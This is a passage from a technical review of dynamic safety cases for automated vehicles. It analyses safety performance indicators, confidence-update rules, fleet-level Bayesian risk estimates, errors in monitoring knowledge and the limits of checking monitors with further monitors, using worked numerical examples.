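Belle and colleagues proposed extending dynamic cases to driving in 2023. In their view, existing techniques suited only a few fields, such as aviation and finance, and GSN lacked adequate symbols for monitors and for rules that update an argument. They plan to add such symbols and to build software that matches sensor data to a catalogue of safety concepts and writes new claims while the car drives. They also want to use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, to predict unforeseen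 hazards so that the manufacturer can prepare the whole fleet for them.

Their paper is a position paper, and parts of the plan look optimistic. They expect deep reinforcement learning to need very few examples, although it usually needs a great many trials. Software would also add claims to the safety case during a drive, before any reviewer had checked them. The more modest methods below leave the claims unchanged and revise the confidence or probabilities attached to them.

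### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to automated driving. Each SPI compares a measurement with a threshold, and under the standard, violating the threshold counts as violating the claim it is attached to. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third element, the *exposure*, which is the time or number of events over which to measure. For example, a threshold of at most two failures has no clear meaning without an exposure, such as ten journeys.

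*Lagging* indicators count outcomes, such as accidents, system failures or interventions by a driver. *Leading* indicators, such as counts of low-confidence classifications or alarms from a perception monitor, give earlier warning. Accidents are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Leading indicators produce data every second, but developers have to justify the link between an event such as a flickering detection and a collision.

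In a purely qualitative safety case, a safety performance indicator (SPI) can either refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a thousand hours without a violation have no direct effect on the claim. Herd and Heinemann wanted good performance to raise confidence gradually and violations to lower it immediately.

### Ten frames at a time

Herd and Heinemann tested their method on a function that helps a car recognise motorway construction sites. They ran its cone detector in the CARLA driving simulator and attached an SPI to the claim about the detector's performance. For each camera frame, the monitor calculates the fraction of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. If it missed at least half, the frame counts as a violation. A frame with no cones counts as a success.

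After every ten frames, the monitor turns its counts into an opinion with the same formulas as for the design-time test. Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. With seven successes, three failures and the usual prior weight of 2:

b = 7/12 = 0.583

d = 3/12 = 0.250

u = 2/12 = 0.167

The first of the update's two steps is cumulative fusion, which adds the new counts to the old ones. The design-time test found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the totals become 2,341 and 109. Belief falls only from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames add little to a record of 2,440 cones.

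The second step applies the penalty using the refuting challenger, the operator for turning belief into disbelief from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Herd and Heinemann describe the size of the shift only in words, as proportional to the belief that the SPI was violated. The calculations below use the simplest formula that fits this description, which multiplies the claim's belief by one minus the window's disbelief, here 1 − 0.250. Their exact figures depend on this reading.

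| Opinion | b | d | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-time test | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Window with three violations | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the counts | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Claim after the penalty | 0.716 | 0.283 | 0.001 |

In the published simulation, the detector misjudged several cones in one scene, probably because they partly hid each other. Belief in the claim dropped, then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night-time drive left some uncertainty because it provided little data. These runs show the rule behaves as intended, but Herd and Heinemann did not test whether lower belief predicts more missed cones later.

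### The case for a penalty

Herd and Heinemann chose this rule deliberately and describe it as non-Bayesian. They argue that a violation is a safety-critical signal requiring prompt action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence that accumulates slowly. A method that adds counts treats the two alike, so after a long test its result would barely change if the detector had just started to miss most of the cones in front of it.

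The problem comes from assuming that the failure rate never changes, and a Bayesian calculation can drop that assumption. Suppose violations occur in 1% of frames in ordinary conditions and in 50% of frames in bad ones, and there is a 1% chance that the car has just entered bad conditions. If the frames are independent, three violations in ten raise that chance to about 91%. This calculation reacts as quickly as the penalty does, and its result is still a probability that engineers can check. However, it requires figures for the bad conditions, which developers may not have, whereas the penalty requires only a threshold and a window length.

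### What the number means after a penalty

Belief in the cone claim is close to the share of cones the detector finds until a penalty is applied, after which it no longer estimates any frequency. Suppose every window contains exactly one violation, so nine frames in ten are good. Adding the counts would leave belief at 0.952 after 20 windows. With the penalty, belief falls to 0.19 by then and would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued.

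The same would eventually happen at any steady rate of violations, however low, because each penalty removes a fraction of all the belief accumulated so far, while a clean window adds only ten successes. Herd and Heinemann suggest letting old evidence lose weight over time, which would help, but they leave the details to future work.

The final belief also depends on the window length. Suppose a detector runs for 100 frames and its only three violations all occur in the first ten. Belief ends at 0.73 with windows of ten frames and at 0.93 with a single window of 100 frames, although the detector's behavior is the same in both cases. A reviewer would need to know the window length to interpret either figure.

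Herd and Heinemann do not state how much uncertainty they added by hand to the design-time opinion, but the speed of recovery depends heavily on it. If they had added none, belief would need about 1,330 clean windows to recover from the window with three violations, or 22 minutes at ten frames a second. If they had moved a fifth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, two clean windows, or two seconds, would be enough.

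### Counting cones and counting frames

Another problem is that the design-time and runtime counts are not evidence about the same claim, which cumulative fusion requires, along with independence, as Herd and colleagues explain in their work on combining opinions. The design-time counts are of cones found and cones missed, while the runtime counts are of frames in which the detector missed fewer than half the cones and frames in which it missed at least half.

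A detector that misses four of every ten cones in every frame never violates the safety performance indicator (SPI). After 1,000 windows without a violation, belief in the claim would still rise from 0.956 to 0.991. The SPI would need to use a much lower threshold, or count individual cones, to catch these misses.

Empty frames make this worse because an hour on a road without cones, at ten frames a second, counts as 36,000 successes and raises belief to 0.997, although the detector had nothing to detect. The monitor should skip all empty frames, or at least those in which the detector correctly reported no cone. Reporting a cone on an empty road is also an error, but this SPI counts only misses.

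The rule also assumes that successive windows are independent. Ten frames last about a second, so the next window usually shows the same cones from slightly closer. If a parked lorry hides a row of cones and every frame for three seconds is a violation, the rule applies three heavy penalties for a single problem, and belief falls from 0.956 to 0.004. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge the assumption and plan to model the correlation between windows.

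The paper's discussion of future work describes a better arrangement, in which leading and lagging indicators would support separate claims under a common parent. Leading indicators could impose immediate penalties on one claim, while slower outcome data would update the other by adding counts. For the cone detector, the first claim might be that it is working normally now, and the second that its long-run miss rate is within the limit. A hidden row of cones could then cast doubt on the first claim without distorting the second.

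### From failed safeguards to accident risk

Denney and Pai calculate how much more dangerous a system has become, which a drop in confidence does not show. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, and they use a bow-tie diagram like the one for the simulated car in the previous section. The threats include obscured runway markings, and the harm is the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. Each barrier has an *integrity*, the probability that it works when needed.

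One barrier switches off the learned perception component when its position estimate can't be trusted. In Denney and Pai's example, this barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so they represent its integrity by a Beta distribution with parameters 24 and 8 and a mean of 0.75. In service, the operator lets the component run longer before the switch-off so that aircraft clear the runway faster. The barrier then fails in four of ten taxi operations. Adding the six successes and four failures gives parameters 30 and 12, and the mean falls to 0.714.

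The same data raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. When Denney and Pai apply both changes to the diagram, the probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations. The new probability is still within the approved risk category, but the *risk ratio*, the current probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49.

In the next step, the operator also delays the emergency brake. The probability of leaving the runway rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and violates the safety target. An aircraft would still complete about 4,000 taxi operations on average before this happened, so the operator could easily believe nothing was wrong. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins *practical drift* and compare it to traffic that routinely exceeds the speed limit. They insist that the definition of a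 failure must stay the same when the operator relaxes a barrier. Otherwise the late switch-offs would no longer count as failures, and the drift would go unrecorded.

The figures are illustrative, but they show that ten operations can establish little. In the first step, integrity falls from 0.75 to 0.714, which is only about half a standard deviation of the original estimate. Denney and Pai's indicator for this barrier allows two failures in ten operations, but a barrier with an integrity of exactly 0.75 would exceed that 47% of the time. They currently carry only the means through the diagram, so the resulting risk ratio does not reflect this uncertainty, though they plan to include it later.

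The counts in the example are also inconsistent. The barrier is needed when the markings are obscured. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes of the barrier, but they count the markings as obscured only in the four operations where it failed. Their published figures imply that the risk along this path rises by a factor of about 1.5. The factor would be about 2.2 if the markings were obscured in all ten operations, and about 1.8 if they were obscured only in those four, in which case the barrier failed every time it was needed.

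The integrity of an emergency brake is the share of times it worked when needed, so developers have to count the times it was needed. If the brake fails because the car didn't detect a pedestrian, the car may not record the failure or the need to brake. Updating the safety case from operating data should therefore work well for safeguards whose use is easy to log, such as handing over to a backup computer, and less well for those that depend on perception.

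Denney and colleagues also describe a simpler rule for updates between missions. If an event has happened *m* times in *N* missions, the expected number in the next *k* missions is *k* × *m*/*N*. Engineers recalculate the probability with the new counts only if the event happens more often than that number, rounded to the nearest integer. This tends to push estimates up, because engineers update after unusually high counts but not after unusually low ones. If two events are expected, three or more will occur about a third of the time by chance. For a safety estimate, erring upward is safer, provided that engineers don't mistake the increase for a real change.

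### What one car can learn from the fleet

A fleet may be safe on average even if one of its cars, used mainly in heavy city traffic, is not. A single accident rate combines how dangerous each operating condition is with how much of its driving a car does in that condition. Popov (2025) separates the two in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*. *CUBICS* weights its situations similarly, but for one detector rather than a car and its fleet.

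Popov's method keeps a Beta distribution for the probability of an accident per mile in each condition. For the mix of conditions, it uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Both are easy to update:

1. Add the miles driven in each condition to the corresponding parameter of the Dirichlet distribution.
2. Add the accidents in each condition to the first parameter of its Beta distribution, and the accident-free miles to the second.
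3. Combine the two to get the distribution of the overall accident probability per mile.

Each car can use its own miles for the first step and the whole fleet's data for the second. This lets it use evidence from other cars' accidents, weighted by the roads it drives on.

Popov demonstrates this with five invented cars, five driving conditions and 100 miles per car. Car 1 drives mostly in the two conditions that were most common beforehand, while car 3 spends 45 miles in the most dangerous one. In a second version, car 3 has two accidents, one in the most dangerous condition and one in another. Popov presents the results as curves, and the table gives the average accident probability per mile calculated from his counts. Before the drives, it was 0.229% for every car.

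| Data used for accident rates | Car 1 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own, no accidents | 0.215% | 0.300% |
| Fleet, no accidents | 0.189% | 0.257% |
| Own, car 3 has two accidents | 0.215% | 0.403% |
| Fleet, car 3 has two accidents | 0.219% | 0.343% |

Car 3's estimated risk rises even when it has no accidents, because it drives in worse conditions than expected. Car 1's own data would never include car 3's accidents. Adding the fleet's data raises car 1's estimated risk from 0.189% to 0.219%. A manufacturer that looked only at the fleet average would miss the difference between the two cars. Popov suggests that the manufacturer could instead issue warnings or recalls only for the cars whose use makes them unsafe.

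Popov also says that the manufacturer's estimates for the two conditions with accidents are more optimistic after the drives than before. But the averages calculated from his counts become less optimistic, rising from 0.66% to 0.70% in one condition and from 0.25% to 0.32% in the other.

The example's invented accident rates are very high, about one accident every 440 miles. At realistic rates, 100 miles of driving would provide almost no evidence of how dangerous a condition is, but would still provide some evidence of the car's own mix of conditions. Separating the two is therefore more useful in practice than in the example, because the fleet can share what it learns about the danger of each condition, which takes enormous mileage to estimate. Popov looked for real data to test the method on, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany did not record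 enough detail.

Pooling assumes that the cars are alike, which stops being true once half the fleet has a newer version of the detector. The method also assumes that every car identifies its operating conditions correctly, and that an accident in one condition is not evidence about the accident rate in another. The last assumption is doubtful for a learned component, because a detector that misses people in dark coats may miss them both in rain and at dusk. In an appendix, Popov shows that strong positive dependence between conditions makes high overall accident rates more probable than they would be if the conditions were independent.

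Accidents are a lagging indicator, so developers learn slowly from them even with a large fleet. They could apply the same calculation to missed pedestrians or late braking, which are far more frequent, if they can reliably detect these events.

### Changing the argument as well as the numbers

When new data lowers a confidence figure, the safety case sometimes needs new evidence or a different argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, the 2025 framework mentioned in the first section, handles this by attaching machine-readable labels to the goals in a GSN diagram. The labels record which monitor checks each goal, how much confidence the goal needs, and roughly how much work it would take to replace its evidence.

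When a monitor flags a failed assumption, or confidence falls below the goal's threshold, the framework reopens the goal. After a software update, it sorts the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to replace first, based on the resources required and the importance to safety. Checks that need few resources can run automatically, and people review the rest. If a cone detector is retrained, for example, the goal that relies on its old test would reopen, while a goal about the brakes could remain valid.

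So far, the researchers have built only the part for use before deployment, which they demonstrate on a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software rewrites part of the safety argument whenever the results change from a probabilistic *model checker*, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. Model checking suits a robot that visits four fixed points and switches between a few modes. It would also suit the rules that govern a car's emergency brake, but it cannot establish how many pedestrians a camera detector misses. To estimate that, the framework would need tests, road data and one of the update rules above.

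The choice of rule determines how often people have to review the case. The framework's example confidence threshold is 0.95, just below the cone detector's initial belief of 0.956. Under Herd and Heinemann's rule, a single violation would lower belief to about 0.88 and reopen the goal. If the software only added counts, reopening the goal would take at least 15 violations with no good frame in between.

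Diemert (2026) concludes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that quantitative methods generally handle changing evidence poorly, rely on subjective inputs and produce results that are hard to interpret. His alternative, Certus, expresses belief in phrases such as "very high belief that this claim is true" and represents them as *fuzzy sets*, which have gradual boundaries. Engineers write rules that set the belief according to the available evidence and the current values of indicators. For the cone detector, a rule might reduce "very high" to "low" when violations exceed a limit. Because the result is a phrase, nobody would mistake it for a miss rate, but someone would still have to justify the limit.

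## Why monitoring knowledge must stay accurate

Every runtime calculation of confidence starts from *monitoring knowledge*, the inputs that the software treats as correct. In the automated valet parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied, these are the current readings of light, rain, fog, snow and speed, the limits that sort the readings into classes, and the probabilities that experts entered for each class. Other methods need reference images, maps or a list of situations. If some of this knowledge is wrong or out of date, the calculation still runs and its result looks as plausible as before.

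### How an error reaches the top claim

In the earlier example of an emergency brake, confidence in the top claim was 0.912 when confidence in the detector was 0.95, and 0.672 when it was 0.70. Suppose the software uses 0.95 for clear air and 0.70 for fog. If the fog sensor fails and reports clear air, the car drives through fog with a reported confidence of 0.912. Confidence in the claims about the brakes and the braking software doesn't offset this error, because those claims don't depend on fog. Confidence in the fourth claim, that the car drives only in tested conditions, should also fall if nobody tested the car in fog, but that claim probably depends on the same sensor.

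The table gives an example of an error in each kind of input.

| Input | Error | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of conditions | The fog sensor reports clear air | Confidence is too high until someone repairs the sensor |
| Threshold | "Heavy rain" starts at too high a limit | Confidence is too high in rain just below the limit |
| Probability table | Experts rate the training data for dusk at 0.95 instead of 0.60 | Confidence is too high every evening |
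| Reference data | Engineers add winter images to the monitor's reference set without retraining the detector | The monitor stays silent in snow, so confidence does not fall |
| Map | The map shows no bus stop where one has opened | The expected number of pedestrians, and so of collisions, is too low |
| List of situations | The list omits smoke from wildfires | The software uses the figure for whichever listed situation the smoke resembles |

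The effect of a wrong reading also depends on how close the true value is to a class limit. In the parking system, visibility below 60 metres is the worst class of fog, and the next class runs from 60 to 244 metres. A reading that is 20 metres too high doesn't change the class when the true visibility is 150 metres, but at 50 metres it moves the fog from the worst class to the next.

A wrong probability table is harder to find than a broken sensor, because every sensor reading is normal. Errors that raise confidence are also harder to find than errors that lower it. If the computed confidence is too low, the car slows down unnecessarily, and someone will probably complain and investigate. If it is too high, the car drives normally until its detector fails when it is needed.

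Even a monitor with accurate knowledge doesn't help if its results never reach anyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists interrupted service and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail, along with incomplete coverage, stale information and incorrect thresholds. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) lists similar problems for software that changes its own behaviour, including noisy sensing, simplifying assumptions, incomplete models and models that drift away from reality.

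### Clear-day results filed under fog

*CUBICS* keeps a separate opinion about a detector for each driving situation, so it works only if each result is filed under the right situation. To test the effect of misfiling, its developers moved up to half of the detector's clear-day results into either snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, or fog at dawn or dusk, for which they had only 22 results. The more results they moved, the better the detector appeared to perform in bad weather. The effect was moderate for snowy nights, where the genuine results diluted the misfiled ones, but even a small share of misfiled results visibly changed the estimate for fog.

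The published counts are enough to work through an example. The detector found 5 of 22 people in fog and about 65% of 4,242 people on clear days. If 22 clear-day results end up under fog, they add about 14.3 hits and 7.7 misses:

expected recall = (5 + 14.3 + 1) / (22 + 22 + 2) = 0.44

u = 2 / (22 + 22 + 2) = 0.043

Without the misfiled results, the expected recall is 0.25 and the uncertainty *u* is 0.083. The error therefore makes the detector look better in fog and the estimate look better supported, although the misfiled results add no evidence about fog. The next table extends the calculation to larger errors.

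| Clear-day results filed under fog | Expected recall in fog | u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 22 (0.5%) | 0.441 | 0.043 |
| 212 (5%) | 0.609 | 0.008 |
| 2,121 (50%) | 0.646 | 0.0009 |

The developers interpret their test more favourably, concluding that misfiling mainly makes the separate opinions less useful and does not lead to overconfidence. They report that uncertainty in the two bad-weather situations stays higher than it originally was for clear days and increases as more results are misfiled. The first observation is correct, but the second contradicts their own formula, in which every added result lowers *u*. Uncertainty increases only for clear days, from 0.0005 to 0.0009, because that situation loses half its results. By then, fog at dawn or dusk appears slightly better tested than clear daylight.

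Engineers are supposed to use the method to find situations with poor recall or too little data. But when 5% of clear-day results are misfiled, fog appears to have neither problem, because its recall is within about four percentage points of the clear-day figure and its uncertainty is not far above the 0.005 for rainy nights.

An error this large is quite possible because clear days far outnumber foggy dawns. If a weather classifier correctly labels 99% of clear-day results and labels the rest as fog, it adds 42 results to the 22 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the results labelled as fog come from clear days. The choice of base rate matters much less, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the expected recall in fog only from 0.22 to 0.28.

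*CUBICS* can divide a result between situations when the weather is uncertain. If the probability of fog is 0.2 and the detector misses someone, the method counts 0.2 of the miss under fog and 0.8 under clear weather. This is better than counting the whole miss under clear weather, but it ignores that a miss makes fog more likely. If the detector misses 75% of people in fog and 35% in clear weather, a full Bayesian calculation would assign 0.35 of the miss to fog. Fixed weights mix the situations and make the detector look better in fog than it is. The simulation with eight situations did not test this, because the software always had the true situation.

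### Evidence from before a change

Correctly filed results can also mislead once something has changed. Suppose a detector succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 trials. The city then installs new street lighting, and the detector succeeds in only 90 of the next 100. Pooling all the results gives:

expected value = (9,900 + 90 + 1) / (10,000 + 100 + 2) = 0.989

The new results alone give an estimate of 91/102, or 0.892. The pooled estimate was 0.990 before the change, and ten failures in 100 trials have barely lowered it. The pooled estimate also appears about a hundred times more certain, because its *u* is 0.0002 instead of 0.020. If the detector continues to succeed 90% of the time, the pooled estimate will stay above 0.95 for about 8,000 trials after the change, including about 800 failures.

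The data could reveal the change much sooner. If the failure rate were still 1%, the chance of ten or more failures in 100 trials would be less than one in ten million. The *CUBICS* paper acknowledges that its method may become overconfident because it never reduces the weight of old observations, and leaves a remedy to future work.

The usual remedy is to *discount* evidence as it ages, as subjective logic does with evidence from an untrustworthy source. A simple rule is to multiply the old counts by 0.99 before adding each new result. After 100 results, the old evidence keeps about 37% of its weight. In the street-lighting example, the estimate would fall to about 0.92, much closer to the 0.89 from the new results alone.

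This discount also limits the detector's evidence to the equivalent of 100 trials, however long it runs. Its *u* cannot fall below 0.020, and even a perfect record falls far short of the about 30,000 trials needed to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. A discount mild enough to preserve that many trials would leave the old evidence with 99.7% of its weight after 100 new results, so the estimate would react hardly any faster than without discounting. Developers therefore need a fast-reacting estimate to detect changes and a slow-reacting one to support the claim.

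Discounting evidence by calendar time can also make a car more willing to drive in rare conditions as its evidence ages. Suppose evidence loses half its weight every three months, and there are no new results from fog for a year. The 22 results from fog at dawn or dusk then count as about 1.4 results. Uncertainty rises from 0.083 to 0.59, as it should, but the expected recall also rises, from 0.25 to 0.39, because it moves back towards the base rate of 0.5. A car that acted on the expected value would therefore become more willing to drive in fog. With a base rate of 0.1, the expected recall would instead fall from 0.22 to 0.15.

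Herd and Heinemann suggest that developers may "conservatively" reduce the weight of slow indicators, such as accident rates, between updates. The fog example shows that reducing the weight is conservative only if the base rate is lower than the current estimate.

### When a change voids old evidence

Discounting is most useful for slow changes that nobody has noticed, because if engineers know what changed, they can work out which results depended on it.

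| Change | Evidence to set aside | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | The old detector's hits and misses, and its monitor's error rates | Brake tests, and how often each situation occurs |
| New camera | Results from the old camera, and the monitor's reference images | Brake tests, and how often each situation occurs |
| New limit for heavy rain | The old division of results by rainfall | The results themselves, once someone has sorted them again |
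| Cones in a new colour | Results for cones | Results for pedestrians |
| Move to another city | How often each situation occurs | Results from situations that are alike in both cities |

Engineers can still use the evidence they set aside. They can run the retrained detector on the old images to see where it differs from its predecessor, or use the old record as a starting belief about the new version. However, the earlier mileage calculations showed that even a modest doubt may leave that record with little value as evidence.

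A company can re-sort its results only if it has stored the software version, the sensor and the original readings with each one. A record that contains only "heavy rain, person found" cannot be re-sorted once the definition of heavy rain changes. The standard UL 4600 covers part of this record-keeping. According to the summary of its clauses in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), developers must link the data behind each safety performance indicator (SPI) to the configuration it came from, and must consider whether a software update requires changes to the SPIs.

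### Deriving monitors from the argument

Someone has to notice a change before anyone can decide which evidence it affects. Companies often monitor whatever data they happen to have, or rely on engineers to judge what matters. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety argument instead:

1. Go through the claims, evidence and assumptions in the argument one at a time.
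2. For each, ask what could foreseeably happen in operation that would defeat it, and write this down as a *challenge claim*.
3. Name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge.
4. Define a monitor to look for that counter-evidence, a criterion for judging the data, and a trigger.

For example, an argument might claim that the test vehicle represents the vehicles on the road. A new sensor on the road vehicles would cast doubt on that claim, so the company has to monitor reports of modifications. The table shows some of the other monitors for the example object detector.

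| Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in the test results by 10% |
| Camera images | Light, colours or other key features fall outside the range in the tests |
| Date of camera calibration | More than six months ago |
| Drift in camera images | Faster than the design assumes |
| Version of the detection software | Not an approved version |

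Several of these monitors are records or office procedures rather than functions in the car. They are simple and can show that evidence no longer applies before the detector makes a mistake. But some triggers are only rough indicators of the fault they are meant to find. A camera knocked out of position yesterday can still pass the six-month check, so the drift monitor is also needed.

The 10% trigger is deliberately strict. In the example, the detector performed much better in tests than required for safety, so a 10% increase in misses would still meet the safety requirement but would show that the test evidence was no longer accurate. Such a small increase is hard to distinguish from chance over short distances. If the detector still averages its test rate of ten misses per 1,000 miles, the fleet will have more than 11 misses in about 30% of 1,000-mile periods. Over 40,000 miles, the trigger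 would go off by chance only about 2% of the time.

When a trigger goes off, the company investigates which parts of the argument are affected. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include in this investigation the possibility that the trigger was set wrongly and raised a false alarm. A trigger that is too lenient is more dangerous, because it never starts an investigation. Their recommendation to review all the criteria regularly, whether or not they have triggered, is therefore essential. They also want a named organisation to be responsible for collecting the information, but this could be difficult for privately owned cars repaired by independent garages.

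*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for further details about each monitored condition, including how often the signal updates, the deadline for a response, and who has authority to confirm or resolve an alarm. The thresholds must also be updated when the safety argument changes. Denney and Pai link each indicator to the claim, assumption or safeguard it concerns, and require the two to stay consistent. If developers tighten the limit on misses from 7% to 5% but leave the old threshold in the software, the monitor will still accept miss rates between 5% and 7%, which the safety case no longer allows.

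The method's main attraction is that it gives a reason for every monitor. But engineers can only use it to find challenges that they can foresee and that concern something in the argument. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy have demonstrated it on one illustrative vehicle and leave evaluation in operation to future work.

### Indicators that check other indicators

An SPI can stay within its threshold while the claim it is attached to is false. Ratiu and colleagues therefore treat the use of SPIs as a separate argument, with claims that the indicators cover the safety case, that the company analyses violations in time, and that its responses work. They list 11 challenges to this argument and propose eight *meta-SPIs*, which measure whether the other indicators work. The table describes five of the eight.

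| Observation | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| An accident happens although no lower-level SPI has crossed its threshold | The SPIs gave no early warning |
| A higher-level SPI crosses its threshold but no lower-level one does | The lower-level SPIs have gaps |
| New violations of an SPI arrive before analysts have dealt with the earlier ones | The analysts are overloaded |
| Nobody can find the cause of a violation | The vehicles don't record enough for a diagnosis |
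| Violations continue after the company has responded | The response was ineffective |

The second of these could expose the weakness in Herd and Heinemann's cone monitor, which does not flag a detector that steadily misses four cones in ten. If the car often braked late for cones, a higher-level SPI for late braking would cross its threshold while the cone SPI stayed within its own. Engineers would then have reason to tighten the cone threshold.

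A single late-braking event without a warning proves little. If the developers expect the lower-level SPIs to give a warning before 90% of late-braking events, one in ten will come without a warning even when everything works as intended. Five or more unwarned events in ten would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A meta-SPI therefore needs its own threshold, which can also be set wrongly, and enough events to apply it to.

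Late braking is far more common than accidents, so it is a better basis for such a check. UL 4600 also strongly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later outcomes and adjusting the indicators accordingly. But both comparisons depend on the car recording the outcome. If the car passes close to a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detected, no indicator at any level changes.

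Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and have not yet validated it. So far, it is useful mainly because it turns a general worry about poor indicators into observations a company can look for in its data.

### Labels that arrive later

A company needs to find some of the errors that its indicators missed. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, stress the need to know when a change after deployment has made a learned component's performance a safety risk. The car lacks ground truth while driving, but the company can obtain it later by having people label a stored sample of the car's recordings. Labels can also come from a few survey cars with better sensors, or from the car's own later images, since a pedestrian who was a blur at 50 metres may be obvious at 15.

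If the car stores only images that caused an alarm, the labels will show how many alarms were false but provide no information about the failures that the monitor missed. The car therefore also has to store randomly chosen images from periods without an alarm.

In the earlier example of a monitor in fog, the software reported one failure in 10,000 frames without an alarm, while the true rate was one in 200. If people label 1,000 such frames, taken from many different journeys, they should find about five failures. If the reported rate were right, the chance of finding two or more would be only 0.5%, so 1,000 labels are enough to expose an error this large. Confirming the reported rate, if it were right, would take about 30,000 labeled frames without a failure.

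The same people can label the weather. If they found that two thirds of the results filed under "fog at dawn" showed clear skies, the company could correct the classifier and sort the results again.

Labels that take weeks to arrive correct the error rates and tables that a car will use the next time it drives in fog, but they come too late for the current drive. People labeling the detector's images can miss the same dim figures that it misses, so recordings from a different sensor are a better source of labels for those figures.

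### Where checks on checks can stop

If an indicator needs another indicator to check it, the second one needs a third, and so on, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. Suppose 2% of errors come from a cause all the checks share, such as a wrong clock, and no check catches them, while each check catches 90% of the other errors that reach it. One check leaves 11.8% of errors undetected, two leave 3.0%, three leave 2.1%, and further checks can't reduce the figure below 2%. After the second check, developers would gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another check of the same kind.

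A chain of checks can reasonably end with an observation that does not depend on the knowledge being checked. For example, neither an insurance claim nor a random sample of images labelled by people depends on the car's fog sensor. Such observations can be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason and at the same time as the car's software. Because they arrive slowly, the car still needs protection in the meantime. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires critical safeguards to keep working on the vehicle when remote monitoring fails.

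### Situations that nobody listed

Even perfect readings and up-to-date tables can't cover a situation that is missing from the list. The overall opinion in *CUBICS* assumes that the listed situations are the only ones, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out anything nobody has encountered or thought of. In practice, the software will usually classify a new situation as one already on the list. If it classifies wildfire smoke as fog, the results recorded in smoke change the estimate for fog. If it classifies the smoke as clear weather, a few dozen failures barely change an estimate based on thousands of clear-day results.

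Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, start from the difficulty of even listing every uncertainty while designing a system. They propose monitors that let the system recognise when it may face a hazard nobody has identified yet. The system should then react immediately and also prompt its developers to redesign and update it. Herd and Heinemann describe three classes of monitor in this work, and for a pedestrian detector they might look like this:

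| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Known conditions and known unknowns | A visibility sensor, because engineers know that fog is a problem |
| Unknown unknowns | A check for unfamiliar images, or for disagreement between lidar and camera |
| Assurance claim points, the marked links between claims and evidence | A regular comparison of simulated and real images, because the argument relies on their resemblance |

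Only the second class of monitor can respond to wildfire smoke that nobody anticipated, and only if the smoke makes the image unusual or affects the sensors differently. Nobody has a representative sample of unlisted hazards for testing such a monitor.

Developers can estimate how often new situations occur by using Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method, which counts the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. If people review 10,000 encounters and find 12 that are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. Suppose developers want a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 and cautiously assume that the detector always fails in new situations, as Kläs and colleagues did for use outside the intended scope. New situations alone would then cause twelve times as many failures as the limit allows. The car would have to recognise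 at least 11 of the 12 and respond safely, even if it never failed anywhere else. The estimate assumes that the reviewers can recognise new situations and that the world does not start to change faster.

Under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, developers are expected to argue that unknown triggering conditions are sufficiently rare. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit, and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any system this complex. Combinations of conditions are the hardest to predict, such as low sun on a wet road during a lane change. Burton and McDermid argue that resolving complete ignorance of a relevant factor takes measures from outside the system. Gansch and Adee likewise recommend observing vehicles in the field and updating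 them after release, and they also recommend redundant components whose uncertainties differ.

An outside observer, such as a crash investigator, can add wildfire smoke to the list after the first accident or near miss. Until then, the confidence computed while driving in smoke will be the value the developers calculated for some other kind of weather.

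## Acting on a loss of confidence

When the computed confidence in a pedestrian detector falls, the car has seconds to respond and can only change how it drives, while the manufacturer has days or months and can change the software, the safety case and the conditions in which the car may drive. If the cause is a patch of fog, the car should slow down, but the manufacturer doesn't need to issue a recall. A fault that appears once in 100,000 encounters will probably not show up in a single drive, so the manufacturer has to find it in the fleet's records.

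### What the car can do in seconds

A car that can no longer rely on its detector can slow down, leave a wider gap, switch to a simpler function (such as following the vehicle ahead by radar, without the camera), pull over, or stop where it is. Engineers call the reduced ways of driving *degraded modes*.

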